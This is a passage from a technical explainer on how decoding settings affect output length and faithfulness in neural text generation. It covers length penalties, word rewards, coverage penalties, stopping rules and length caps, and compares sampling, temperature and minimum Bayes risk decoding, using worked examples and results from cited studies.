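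The constant 5 in the Google form weakens the length correction for short texts. Going from 4 tokens to 8 doubles the divisor under plain division but multiplies it by only 1.44 under the Google form with α = 1. Going from 40 tokens to 80 also doubles it under plain division, and multiplies it by 1.89 under the Google form. The formulas therefore differ much more for headlines than for paragraphs, and an α tuned for one formula can be wrong for the other.

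The word reward adds a fixed amount γ for every token. The bounded version stops adding it once the text reaches an expected length, usually the source length times the average ratio of output to source length in the training data. Yang and colleagues instead used a small network to predict the ratio from each source sentence.

The coverage penalty lowers the score of a translation that ignores part of the source. It uses the model's attention weights, which show how much each output word draws on each source word and add up to 1 for every output word. If A is the total attention that one source word receives from the whole output, then

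coverage penalty = β × sum over the source words of ln(A or 1, whichever is smaller)

If three source words have totals of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, their logarithms are 0, −0.11 and −1.61. With β = 0.2, the penalty is −0.34, nearly all of it from the third word.

This penalty discourages omissions but not additions. An invented word also distributes an attention of 1 over the source words, so it can only raise their totals. If it adds 0.3 to the third word's total, the penalty shrinks to −0.16, and the translation scores better for containing an unsupported word.

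Wu and colleagues tuned both settings on English-to-French translation. BLEU was 30.3 with neither correction. It was 31.4 with β = 0.2 alone, and adding a small α did not improve it. With α = 1 and β = 1 it fell to 27.2. After further training with BLEU-like rewards, the corrections made almost no difference, probably because the model had already learned to translate the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues did not count unsupported words in any of these tests.

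### A supported text and a longer one

Suppose an article reports that a mine reopened and gives no reason. One candidate summary is "The mine reopened", which has four tokens, counting the end token, and a log-probability of −2.8. Another is "The mine reopened after a long strike", which invents the strike and has eight tokens and a log-probability of −4.8.

| Scoring | Short text | Long text | Returned |
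|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −2.80 | −4.80 | Short |
| Division by length | −0.70 | −0.60 | Long |
| Division by n^0.6 | −1.22 | −1.38 | Short |
| Google form, α = 1, no coverage penalty | −1.87 | −2.22 | Short |
| Word reward, γ = 0.4 | −1.20 | −1.60 | Short |
| Word reward, γ = 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Long |

The four extra tokens have a total negative log-probability of 2.0, or 0.5 each, while the tokens of the short text average 0.7. Dividing by length therefore raises the score of the longer text, as it does whenever the added tokens are easier to predict, on average, than the text before them. This comparison doesn't check whether the source supports the addition. Stock phrases are easy to predict, and Wang and Sennrich found that on unfamiliar inputs, so are the later words of a sentence unrelated to the source.

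With division by a power of length, the choice flips when the two scores are equal:

2.8 / 4^α = 4.8 / 8^α, so 2^α = 4.8 / 2.8 and α ≈ 0.78

When α is below 0.78, the search returns the supported text, and above that it returns the text with the invented strike. The Google form switches to the invented strike only at α ≈ 1.47, and the word reward does so at γ = 0.5. How well the bounded word reward prevents additions depends on how accurately the expected length is estimated. If the estimate is four tokens, both texts get the same reward and the short one always wins. If it is eight, the bound makes no difference.

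### Which way the setting pushes

In the usual software, a higher length penalty gives longer texts, despite its name. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the official documentation for a widely used library of language models, explains that the software divides a text's log-probability by its length raised to the power of `length_penalty`. Log-probabilities are negative, so a larger divisor brings the score closer to zero, and long texts gain the most. Compared with raw scores, values above 0 favour longer texts and values below 0 favour shorter ones.

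The documentation once described the setting only as an exponential penalty to the length, with a default of 1, according to the developer sshleifer, in *[generate] Increasing length_penalty makes generations longer*, who also reported that fairseq, another common library, had the same logic. Even the report reversed the direction in one of its two proposed remedies, which was to document that a higher value probably makes outputs *shorter*, contradicting its own title. Explanations based on the name instead of the formula can contain the same mistake, so it is safest to run a few dozen inputs at 0 and at 2 and compare the average lengths.

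Lowering the length penalty from its default of 1 to 0.5 shortens outputs, even though 0.5 is still above 0. The penalty affects only beam-based decoding, so it does nothing for a chat model that samples.

The same report gives a small example of how the length penalty can change a summary's content. A BART model trained on XSum summarised a short text in which the power company PG&E announces planned blackouts for nearly 800,000 customers. With a length penalty of 1, the summary described the company as cutting power to "tens of thousands of customers across the state". With a penalty of 2, this became "homes and businesses in the north-east of the state", although the text doesn't mention the north-east. The shorter summary already gave the wrong number of customers and presented a planned blackout as a completed one, and the higher penalty added another error.

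### Length correction and wide beams

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the damage from wide beams in translation is mostly a problem of length. In their example, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1 and ranks 622nd after the first step, so an ordinary beam drops it. By the third step, the correct translation already has a lower score than −10.1, so a beam wide enough to keep the empty translation will return it. Exact search for the most probable translation also returns empty text for many sentences.

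Yang and colleagues give two related reasons why outputs get shorter as the beam widens. A wider beam reaches the end token earlier, and shorter finished candidates have better raw scores.

Murray and Chiang tested the corrections on four translation systems. The table gives BLEU for Russian-to-English translation, with the ratio of output length to reference length in brackets.

| Beam width | No correction | Word reward | Division by length |
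|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 (0.90) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.2 (0.96) |
| 100 | 23.3 (0.84) | 26.5 (0.98) | 26.3 (0.96) |
| 1000 | 3.7 (0.31) | 25.7 (1.02) | 25.3 (1.02) |

Without a correction, 37.3% of the outputs were empty at a beam width of 1000. With either correction, quality was stable up to a width of 150 and about one point lower at 1000. The corrected outputs at 1000 were nearly the right length, so something other than brevity caused the drop.

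They tuned γ by comparing lengths. After translating about 1,000 sentences, they updated it with

new γ = old γ + 0.2 × (average reference length − average output length)

and limited each change to 0.1. The result depended on the system and the beam width. For Russian to English, γ fell from 0.72 at a width of 10 to 0.56 at a width of 1000. At a width of 10 it was 1.20 for French to English but 0.35 for English to French, even though both systems had the same architecture and training data. In the mine example, the French-to-English value would return the invented strike and the English-to-French value would not. Tuning took 7 minutes for the small French-to-English system at a width of 10, and almost 18 hours for the large German-to-English one at a width of 75.

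Dividing the score by length does not always restore normal lengths. With this method and beams of about 15, Yang and colleagues' Chinese-to-English system still produced translations 11% shorter than the references. The bounded word reward brought them to within 2% of the reference length and raised BLEU by 1.7 points.

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search shows most clearly what length normalisation does, because its results don't depend on which texts beam search happens to prune. Their original rule for abandoning weak branches works only for raw scores, because an average score can rise as a text grows. They therefore gave each possible final length its own limit, calculated from the average score of a text that beam search had already found. In the mine example, the short text averages −0.7 per token, so the search drops an eight-token text only if its total falls below −5.6. It keeps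 the one about the strike, which totals −4.8.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on about half of their test sentences, again with BLEU and the length ratio:

| Scoring | Beam width 10 | Beam width 30 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 37.0 (1.00) | 36.7 (0.98) | 27.2 (0.74) |
| Divided by length | 36.3 (1.03) | 36.3 (1.04) | 36.4 (1.03) |

When scores were divided by length, a more thorough search no longer did any damage, but the translations came out 3% to 4% too long. When Stahlberg and Byrne instead forced the exact search to match the length of the translation from an ordinary beam of 10, it reached 37.0 BLEU, the same as that beam. It reached 37.9 when they gave it the length of the human reference. Knowing the right length therefore helped more than a better search or a length formula.

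All of these experiments measured overlap with references. They show that length correction prevents truncated translations at wide beams, but a translation of the right length can still be unrelated to the source.

### The length penalty and repeated output

The closest thing to a direct test of how the length penalty affects faithfulness comes from speech recognition. In *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-Domain Utterances*, Keung, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained a model on audiobooks and ran it on 39,323 short recordings of everyday British conversation. It produced transcripts of at least 200 characters for 170 of them, often repeating the same syllable. For one 13-second recording, it produced a long run of "HU", which nobody had said.

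The researchers tried beam widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and none of them changed the repetitive outputs. They then lowered α in the Google form from its original value of 1.0:

| α | Recordings still over 200 characters | Word error rate, audiobooks | Word error rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 170 | 4.7% | 38.3% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 4.9% | 38.6% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 5.3% | 38.8% |
| 0.4 | 13 | 5.9% | 39.6% |
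| 0.0 | 11 | 6.7% | 40.6% |

The researchers had picked these 170 recordings because they failed at α = 1.0, so the count could only fall, but a fall to 11 is far too large for that selection to explain. The repetition also appeared at a width of 1, where the length penalty has no effect because all the options at each step are equally long, so the model itself must have started the loops. With a wider beam and a lower α, a shorter finished transcript can outscore the loop.

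However, the word error rate on familiar recordings rose by two points, probably because the search now dropped words. Tuning α on audiobooks alone would have favoured 1.0, the value that caused the worst looping on conversations.

Direct tests of this kind are rare. Keung and colleagues counted only extreme repetition, which is easy to spot, and did not count plausible invented words in transcripts of normal length. For image captions, *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) found that length normalisation made captions longer and lowered BLEU, but it did not count mentions of objects absent from the images. For summaries, the evidence is mostly indirect and concerns how errors change with output length, regardless of what produced that length.

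### When the search stops

The stopping rule also affects output length. With raw scores, the search can stop as soon as its best candidate is finished, because adding words to an unfinished candidate can't raise its score. When scores are divided by length, an unfinished candidate's average may still improve, so the same rule can end the search too early and favour short outputs.

Yang and colleagues describe a rule that never stops too early. It divides the log-probability of the best unfinished text by the maximum allowed length and stops only when the result is no better than the best finished score. In the mine example, "The mine reopened" finishes with an average log-probability of −0.70. If the unfinished text has a log-probability of −2.9 after four tokens and the limit is ten tokens, its average could still rise as high as −0.29, so the search continues and finds the version that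 mentions the strike. In their experiments, the rule raised BLEU by about 0.9 points and lengthened the translations from 89% to 92% of the reference length.

Hugging Face's `early_stopping` setting has three options. With `True`, the search stops once it has as many finished candidates as the beam width. With `False`, it stops when a better candidate is very unlikely, and with `"never"`, it stops only when a better one is impossible. If a summariser tends to add details that aren't in the source, `True` slightly limits this, because the search often stops before long candidates finish.

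*A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) makes the stopping rule adjustable with a patience factor, which multiplies the number of finished candidates that the search waits for. The paper used a factor of 2 for translation and 0.5 for summarisation. With a beam of 4, a summariser would stop after two finished candidates instead of four. The study measured general quality, so it is unknown whether a lower patience factor also makes summaries more faithful.

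### Minimum and maximum lengths

A hard minimum length forbids the end token until the text reaches a given number of tokens. The beam may already hold texts that suit a shorter length. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) reports that the search has by then discarded the candidates that would have led to a good longer text, so it fills the remaining space with repetition or with additions that sometimes contradict what came before. In one example, a sentence says that something was the only way to the top of an island and then adds that it wasn't.

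A minimum length is riskiest when the source is short. Some of the language models that Bao and colleagues tested hallucinated more on short passages, although the researchers had expected longer passages to cause more hallucinations. In a sample of these summaries, they found that the models often added information missing from the passage. They did not impose a minimum length, but a fixed one would also encourage models to add information, since a two-sentence source cannot support an eighty-token summary. If a product needs a minimum, a fraction of the source length is safer than a constant.

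A hard maximum length cuts off text, which makes loops shorter but doesn't prevent them. In Keung and colleagues' system, a cap of 150 word pieces still allowed transcripts of about 750 characters. A cap that depends on the input works better. They trained a second model to predict the length of each transcript from the audio and cut every output at a multiple of the prediction.

| Cut at | Recordings still over 200 characters | Word error rate, audiobooks |
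|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × predicted length | 4 | 11.4% |
| 1.1 × | 7 | 7.4% |
| 1.2 × | 7 | 5.6% |
| 1.3 × | 10 | 4.7% |

A cap of 1.3 times the predicted length removed nearly all the long loops without reducing accuracy on audiobooks, which no value of α achieved. The cap did not correct the words that remained. Wu and colleagues' simpler rule limits the output to twice the source length. It needs no second model and suits translation, where source and output lengths are closely related.

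Cutting off text at the length limit can make it unfaithful, because a sentence that stops before "except in children" or "according to the defence" may contradict the source. The software should drop the unfinished sentence after a cut. Counting how many outputs reach the limit is also useful, since a well-chosen limit rarely takes effect on normal inputs.

The usual way to control the length of a chat model's output is through the prompt. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, asked Llama-3-8B for 50-word summaries and got an average of 52.7 words, with a standard deviation of 16.6. Starting the model's answer with a restatement of the instruction brought the average to 49.6 and the standard deviation to 4.9. The model kept to a requested number of sentences almost perfectly, but it wrote longer sentences when asked for fewer. One-sentence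 summaries averaged 50 words, while eight-sentence summaries averaged 22 words per sentence, so limiting the number of sentences only weakly limits content. None of the paper's seven measures tested faithfulness.

### Do longer outputs contain more unsupported content?

Longer texts contain more statements, so they usually contain more errors in total. In most of the evidence, each additional statement is also less reliable than the earlier ones.

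*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) measured this in 1,500 image descriptions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote with greedy search. The study split the descriptions into 4,989 claims and checked each mentioned object against the image:

| Position of the claim | Mentioned objects that were absent |
|---|---|
| First | 4.1% |
| Second | 6.8% |
| Third | 9.7% |
| Fourth or later | 17.9% |

Other studies also link longer image descriptions to more hallucination. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that InstructBLIP hallucinated objects about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that mentions of objects absent from the image cluster towards the end of captions. The safe length depends on the model, though, because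 training can make hallucination rise less with length. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model trained to prefer its more reliable answers had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the original model had at 40%.

Summaries show a similar pattern. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that faithfulness drops significantly towards the end of long summaries, such as those of 800 words. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) found that clinical summaries became less faithful as their average length increased.

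Most of these comparisons are between positions or between outputs that differ in more than length. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, in which GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and only the requested number of words changed. An automatic checker split each biography into single facts and looked them up on Wikipedia, then through Google if necessary. The share of correct facts was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

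The averages understate the error rate of the added text. If facts are spread evenly over the words and the first 100 words are equally accurate in every version, the second 100 words must be about 89.9% correct, since (94.5 + 89.9) / 2 = 92.2. Their error rate would then be about 10%, compared with 5.5% for the first 100.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the fall in accuracy. To test whether early errors lead to later ones, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The second sentence was almost as accurate as before (91.5% against 92.0%), and the rest was slightly more accurate. Continuing a longer text did not reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, so they conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first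 and then runs out of it.

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) favours the explanation that Zhao and colleagues reject, a snowball effect in which an early mistake in an image description leads to more. Its evidence is that errors cluster late in the text, but this would also happen if the model ran out of details that the image supports. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tried to separate length from content by keeping the number of sentences in the prompt constant while varying how much of the image they described. The model was more prone to hallucinate when the description in the prompt was incomplete, so length alone cannot be the cause.

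The biographies had no source text, so Zhao and colleagues measured factuality rather than faithfulness, but the explanation carries over easily to summarisation. A summariser that has already used the main points of a short article has little supported material left, and a higher length penalty or a minimum length makes it continue anyway. If this is right, the best length depends on how much the source contains, and a fixed target will be too long for some inputs and too short for others.

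Bao and colleagues note that the relation between hallucination and summary length is hard to study by comparing models, because each model has its own typical length.

### An order for tuning

Length should come first, because a wrong length can hide or imitate the effect of a different beam width.

1. Choose a target length from what the sources support. Human references are a good guide for translation. They are a poor one for data like XSum, where the references themselves contain unsupported details.
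2. Set the beam width to 4 and the minimum length to zero, and choose a generous maximum that depends on the input. Then adjust α or γ until the average output length matches the target. A modest α with the Google form, or a bounded word reward, is a cautious starting point.
3. Repeat this on unfamiliar inputs, and look for loops and outputs that reach the maximum. If only these inputs go wrong, a cap based on the expected length costs less than a lower α for everything.
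4. Compare beam widths, and readjust the length setting at each width before comparing. Murray and Chiang's best γ changed with every width, so a fixed value would make the wider beam look worse or better than it is.
5. Read the added sentences by hand. For the same inputs, compare the outputs under the two best length settings and mark only what the longer version adds.

The last step shows errors that an average hides. Suppose 100 summaries contain 200 sentences at a low length penalty, 20 of them unsupported, and 240 sentences at a higher one, 32 of them unsupported. The error rate rises only from 10% to about 13%, but if the first 200 sentences are the same, 12 of the 40 added sentences, or 30%, are unsupported. The other 28 may still be worth including if readers need the extra coverage, but only someone who has read them can judge that.

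## Sampling, and choosing among samples by agreement

Most chat systems sample instead of searching, which carries a different risk because sampling sometimes picks a token to which the model assigns low probability. Sampling also lets a system draw many texts and return the one that agrees best with the others.

### What randomness does to a single fact

Suppose an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and a summariser is about to write the year. It gives "2019" a probability of 0.85, "2014" 0.10, "2020" 0.03 and "2018" 0.02. The table shows how often each setting produces a wrong year, and how often a summary with five such details contains at least one error.

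| Setting | Wrong year | At least one error in five details |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.5% | 7% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 10.5% | 43% |
| Plain sampling | 15% | 56% |

With p = 0.8, "2019" is the only allowed token. Raising p to 0.9 also allows "2014", which increases the chance of an error from zero to one in ten.

In this example the model's favourite token is the correct one. If the favourite is wrong, greedy search makes the same mistake every time, while sampling sometimes gets the fact right. Which of the two does better overall depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality. Suppose they match perfectly, so that tokens with a probability of 0.85 are right 85% of the time. Greedy search then has an 85% chance of being right here. Sampling picks each token with its own probability, and that token is right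 with the same probability, so its chance is

0.85² + 0.10² + 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.73

A sum of squared probabilities like this can never exceed the largest probability. So on a single token, sampling can do better than greedy search only if the probabilities are wrong, for example because the model is too confident in a wrong top choice. The calculation leaves out how a wrong token affects the words after it.

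### Sampled summaries of news articles

Wan and colleagues ran nucleus sampling at five values of p alongside their beam-width experiment, with the same two summarisers and the same test articles. These are the DAE error rates in per cent:

| Setting | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 8.15 | 15.44 | 65.35 | 68.33 |
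| p = 0.1 | 8.17 | 15.44 | 76.07 | 68.33 |
| p = 0.3 | 8.40 | 15.72 | 76.35 | 69.23 |
| p = 0.5 | 10.05 | 17.25 | 75.31 | 70.07 |
| p = 0.7 | 12.64 | 20.97 | 76.11 | 72.72 |
| p = 0.9 | 21.61 | 28.53 | 76.20 | 76.23 |

On CNN/DailyMail, BART's error rate at p = 0.9 is more than two and a half times its rate at p = 0.1, and more than six times its 3.30% rate with a beam of 10. The rate rises by about 4.5 points between p = 0.1 and 0.7, and by another 9 between 0.7 and 0.9. FactCC accepts 69.6% of BART's greedy summaries but only 54.1% of those sampled at p = 0.9.

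The XSum column for BART looks faulty. At p = 0.1, sampling can pick only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.1, which is nearly always, so the output should be almost identical to greedy search. This holds for PEGASUS on both datasets and for BART on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, however, BART at p = 0.1 is almost 11 points worse than greedy search, and its error rate hardly changes between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. ROUGE-L is also flat, at about 31 for every value of p, against 36 for greedy search. All five runs probably used roughly the same high value of p by mistake. The figure at p = 0.9 is close to that of PEGASUS and may well be right, but the other four rows can't be used to judge the effect of p.

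The human ratings, for BART at p = 0.9, agree with the automatic scores. On CNN/DailyMail, 81.5% of the sampled summaries had no error, against 92.5% with greedy search and 98.0% with beam search. On XSum, the figures were 32.0%, 45.0% and 43.5%. Sampling is behind greedy search by about 3.3 standard errors on CNN/DailyMail and 2.7 on XSum, even treating the samples as independent, so both gaps are probably real. More than half of the sampled XSum summaries contained a major error. Raters also chose the sampled summaries as the least informative on both datasets.

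The evidence against sampling from a fine-tuned summariser is therefore strong. If a product has to sample, for instance to offer several versions of a summary, a p of 0.5 or less keeps most of the faithfulness of greedy search.

### General-purpose models in 2024

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared fourteen decoding methods on the Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023. One of their tests used FActScore, which splits a text into small statements and gives the percentage that are correct. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version trained to follow instructions:

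| Method | FActScore |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 47.80 |
| Typical sampling | 46.55 |
| Temperature sampling | 45.06 |
| Top-p | 44.78 |
| Greedy search | 44.74 |
| Top-k | 44.11 |

Top-k draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and typical sampling favors tokens whose surprise is close to the average. Shi and colleagues conclude that search produces fewer hallucinations than sampling, since the three best methods were all forms of search. But greedy search, also a form of search, scored lower than four of the six sampling methods. For most methods, the researchers also picked the best of several settings on each dataset, which gives those methods a small advantage over greedy search, which has no settings to tune. The result supports a modest benefit from beam search and shows hardly any difference between greedy search and ordinary sampling. It concerns factuality rather than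 faithfulness, because the model wrote from memory without a source text.

Shi and colleagues' other main finding, which has held up better, is that training a model to follow instructions makes it less sensitive to the decoder. The base model solved between 7.8% and 21.2% of a set of programming problems, depending on the decoding method, and the chat model solved between 16.0% and 21.6%. The chat model's next-token probabilities are much more concentrated. Shi and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The average entropy on maths problems was 1.05 for the base model and 0.27 for the chat model, and on news text it was 2.37 and 0.52. When one token has nearly all the probability, sampling and greedy search usually pick the same one.

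Summarisation appeared to be an exception, since the spread between methods was about as large for the chat model as for the base model. On XSum, this is due to one method, DoLa, which compares the predictions of different network layers and often failed to end the chat model's texts properly. Without DoLa, ROUGE-L ranges only from 15.8 to 17.0 for the chat model, compared with 20.2 to 27.9 for the base model.

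### Temperature in current models

Experiments from 2026 mostly find that temperature has little effect on how well a model keeps to its source. The best is an extra test in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. Liu and colleagues had people compare summaries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 with human-written ones, and repeated the comparison on 120 documents under several settings. The table shows how often raters judged the human summary more faithful, so a lower number is better for the models.

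| Setting | Human summary more faithful |
|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0 | 68% |
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0.3 | 69% |
| Detailed prompt, temperature 0.7 | 69% |
| One-sentence prompt, temperature 0 | 74% |
| Model lists the main claims first, then writes | 65% |
| Model checks and revises its own draft | 64% |

A one-point difference on 120 documents is too small to be meaningful, but a large effect of temperature would have been visible. Changes to the prompt moved the figure by three to six points, which is also close to the smallest difference 120 documents can resolve, but suggests that the prompt is the first thing to work on. Both sampled settings also used top-p with p = 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens, and no setting used a temperature above 0.7.

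*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, scoring answers by their similarity to a reference answer and to the context the model had received. For most models, both scores stayed within 0.01 to 0.02 across these temperatures. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose similarity to the reference answer fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. Because a model can be this sensitive to temperature, it is worth testing the setting at least once before ignoring it.

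*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) concludes that setting the temperature to zero can raise the hallucination rate for the majority of models. The evidence is thin, because the 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware split 41 to 49 on which temperature was more faithful. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven almost half the time. The more useful finding is that temperature affected overall accuracy much less than the choice of model did. The best and worst temperatures for the same model rarely differed by more than 3 points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

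*Grounded Optimization* (2026) found mixed effects of temperature when GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, a task in which every statement should come from the original. Detected hallucinations fell from 62 at temperature 0 to 45 at temperature 1 without safeguards, but rose from 3 to 6 with a full set of safeguards. Judging from the counts and averages, there were only 25 documents at each setting, and errors varied so much between documents that the paper presents the falling trend cautiously. The safeguards cut errors by 87% to 95%, far more than any change in temperature did, although part of that reduction arises because the detector and the safeguards share rules.

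Recall from memory is similarly stable. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, keeping everything else the same. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model.

These results fit the entropy measurements from 2024. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, sampling at temperature 1 picks something else one time in a hundred, and much of that variation is harmless rewording. At temperature 0, the model still makes the errors it rates most probable, and sampling sometimes avoids them. The small gains and losses in faithfulness roughly cancel.

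The average can still hide a few points in a text where the choice of token matters a great deal. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) intervened during generation to lower what it calls decoding risk, then checked the claims in the rest of the response against the web. The share of unsupported claims fell by 13 to 33 percentage points in all six comparisons, with responses as long and as informative as before. These figures are for the best version of the intervention, selected after the results were known, so they are an upper limit on what such a method could achieve. They also measure factuality rather than faithfulness. Still, they are a reason not to conclude from the flat temperature curves that decoding no longer matters.

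For image descriptions, the errors that remain at temperature 0 are the main problem. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-1.5 at temperature 0 with a limit of 512 tokens, and 51.0% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Reducing randomness further can't remove these errors. The paper's method, which changes the model's internal activations as it writes, lowered the rate to 30.8%. Yin and colleagues did not test the same model with sampling, so their results don't show how much worse sampling would be.

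### Which settings a hosted model offers

In 2024, Shi and colleagues noted that the interfaces to the strongest models offered only temperature and top-p. In tests in spring 2026, Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 through the providers' interfaces and left top-p, top-k and the penalties for repeated words at their defaults. Anyone who needs a beam width or a length penalty will therefore usually have to run a model with downloadable weights. The settings can differ between models from the same provider, so it's worth checking the current documentation for the exact model.

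Many interfaces don't return token probabilities, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025). Without them, a user cannot compute the average log-probability and use it as a warning sign. But minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding needs only several outputs for the same input, which any hosted model that samples can produce.

### How MBR decoding works

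MBR decoding starts from a pool of n outputs, y1 to yn, which the model samples independently for the same source. A similarity function u compares two texts and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. The score of each candidate is its average similarity to the pool:

score(yi) = (1/n) × [u(yi, y1) + u(yi, y2) + ... + u(yi, yn)]

The decoder returns the candidate with the highest score. The name comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected loss. Here the loss is dissimilarity, and the samples represent the model's possible outputs. The sum includes the candidate's similarity to itself, which adds the same amount to every score and so does not affect the ranking.

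A medical translation model turned the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden" into "Do not pass it." Suppose four samples are "We found him", "We have found him", "We have found it" and "Do not pass it". A simple measure of similarity between two texts is twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. "We found him" and "We have found him" share three words and have seven in total, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. The last column gives each candidate's average similarity to the other three.

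| | We found him | We have found him | We have found it | Do not pass it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We found him | – | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| We have found him | 0.86 | – | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| We have found it | 0.57 | 0.75 | – | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Do not pass it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | – | 0.08 |

"We have found him" has the highest average similarity, and the hallucination has the lowest by a wide margin. The comparison doesn't use the model's probabilities. "Do not pass it" could be the most probable of the four texts and still not be chosen, because nothing else in the pool resembles it. A search for the most probable text considers each of the many wordings of a correct translation separately, while average similarity gives a wording a higher score when other samples resemble it.

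Shi and colleagues found a related method, self-consistency, useful for questions with short answers. It samples several solutions and returns the most common answer, and with it sampling could outperform the search methods. MBR decoding extends this idea to texts where no two samples are identical.

### Fewer hallucinations and copies in translation

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether choosing among samples by agreement avoids the known failures of beam search. They drew up to 100 samples per sentence and compared the results with beam search of width 5. In most experiments, they measured similarity between samples with chrF (a score for overlap in short runs of characters).

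To study domain shift, they trained on medical texts and tested on the same four unfamiliar fields as Wang and Sennrich. MBR decoding produced fewer hallucinations than beam search or single random samples, and its translations scored better overall than beam search's in two of the four fields. On familiar text, it came close to beam search as the pool of samples grew but did not surpass it.

A translation counts as a hallucination in this experiment only if it shares practically no character sequences with the human reference (a chrF score below 0.01). This definition more or less covers "Do not pass it", but a fluent translation with a wrong dose or name would not count. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement removes outputs unrelated to the source, but it doesn't show whether agreement removes smaller errors.

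The test with copies shows the mechanism more clearly. Müller and Sennrich replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the translations in the training data with copies of the source. With few copies, beam search and MBR decoding performed about equally well. When around 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search returned a copy for about 50% of the sentences, and MBR decoding for less than 10%. With 5% to 25% copies, MBR decoding scored much higher, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic to German.

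A model trained on data with 10% copies gives the copy of a sentence a probability of roughly 0.1, far more than any one wording of a good translation. But only about ten of 100 samples are copies. Suppose each sample is scored by its average similarity to the pool. If the copies resemble only one another, each copy scores about 0.1. If the 90 translations have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another, each translation scores about 0.45.

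Quality also rose steadily as the pool grew from 5 samples to 100, without the decline that wide beams cause. Each additional sample is both a new candidate and another comparison for every other candidate, so the scores become more accurate as the pool grows.

### What the similarity function rewards

The similarity function determines what counts as agreement, and some functions favour texts with more content. Suppose an article gives no reason for a mine's reopening, and the pool contains the four summaries below. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in another sample. Recall is the share of the other sample's words that also occur in the candidate. The table gives each candidate's average precision and recall against the other three summaries.

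| Candidate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The mine reopened | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| The mine reopened after a long strike | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| The mine reopened after heavy investment | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| The mine reopened after a safety review | 0.57 | 0.79 |

No two samples give the same reason for the mine's reopening. Scoring agreement by precision selects the short summary, which the article supports. Scoring it by recall selects a summary with an invented reason, because a longer text covers more of the words in the other samples.

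Müller and Sennrich's measurements show this effect on length. For German to French, the average human translation had 20.2 tokens:

| Method | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.2 |
| Single random samples | 20.0 |
| Beam search with length normalisation | 19.6 |
| MBR with chrF weighted towards precision | 18.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.6 |
| MBR with METEOR | 20.4 |
| MBR with chrF weighted towards recall | 20.9 |

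METEOR is another overlap score that favours recall. Müller and Sennrich also tried averaging the scores from both directions of comparison, but the translations were still slightly too short. Because the choice of utility function can affect output length much as a length penalty does, anyone who switches to MBR decoding should compare output lengths again.

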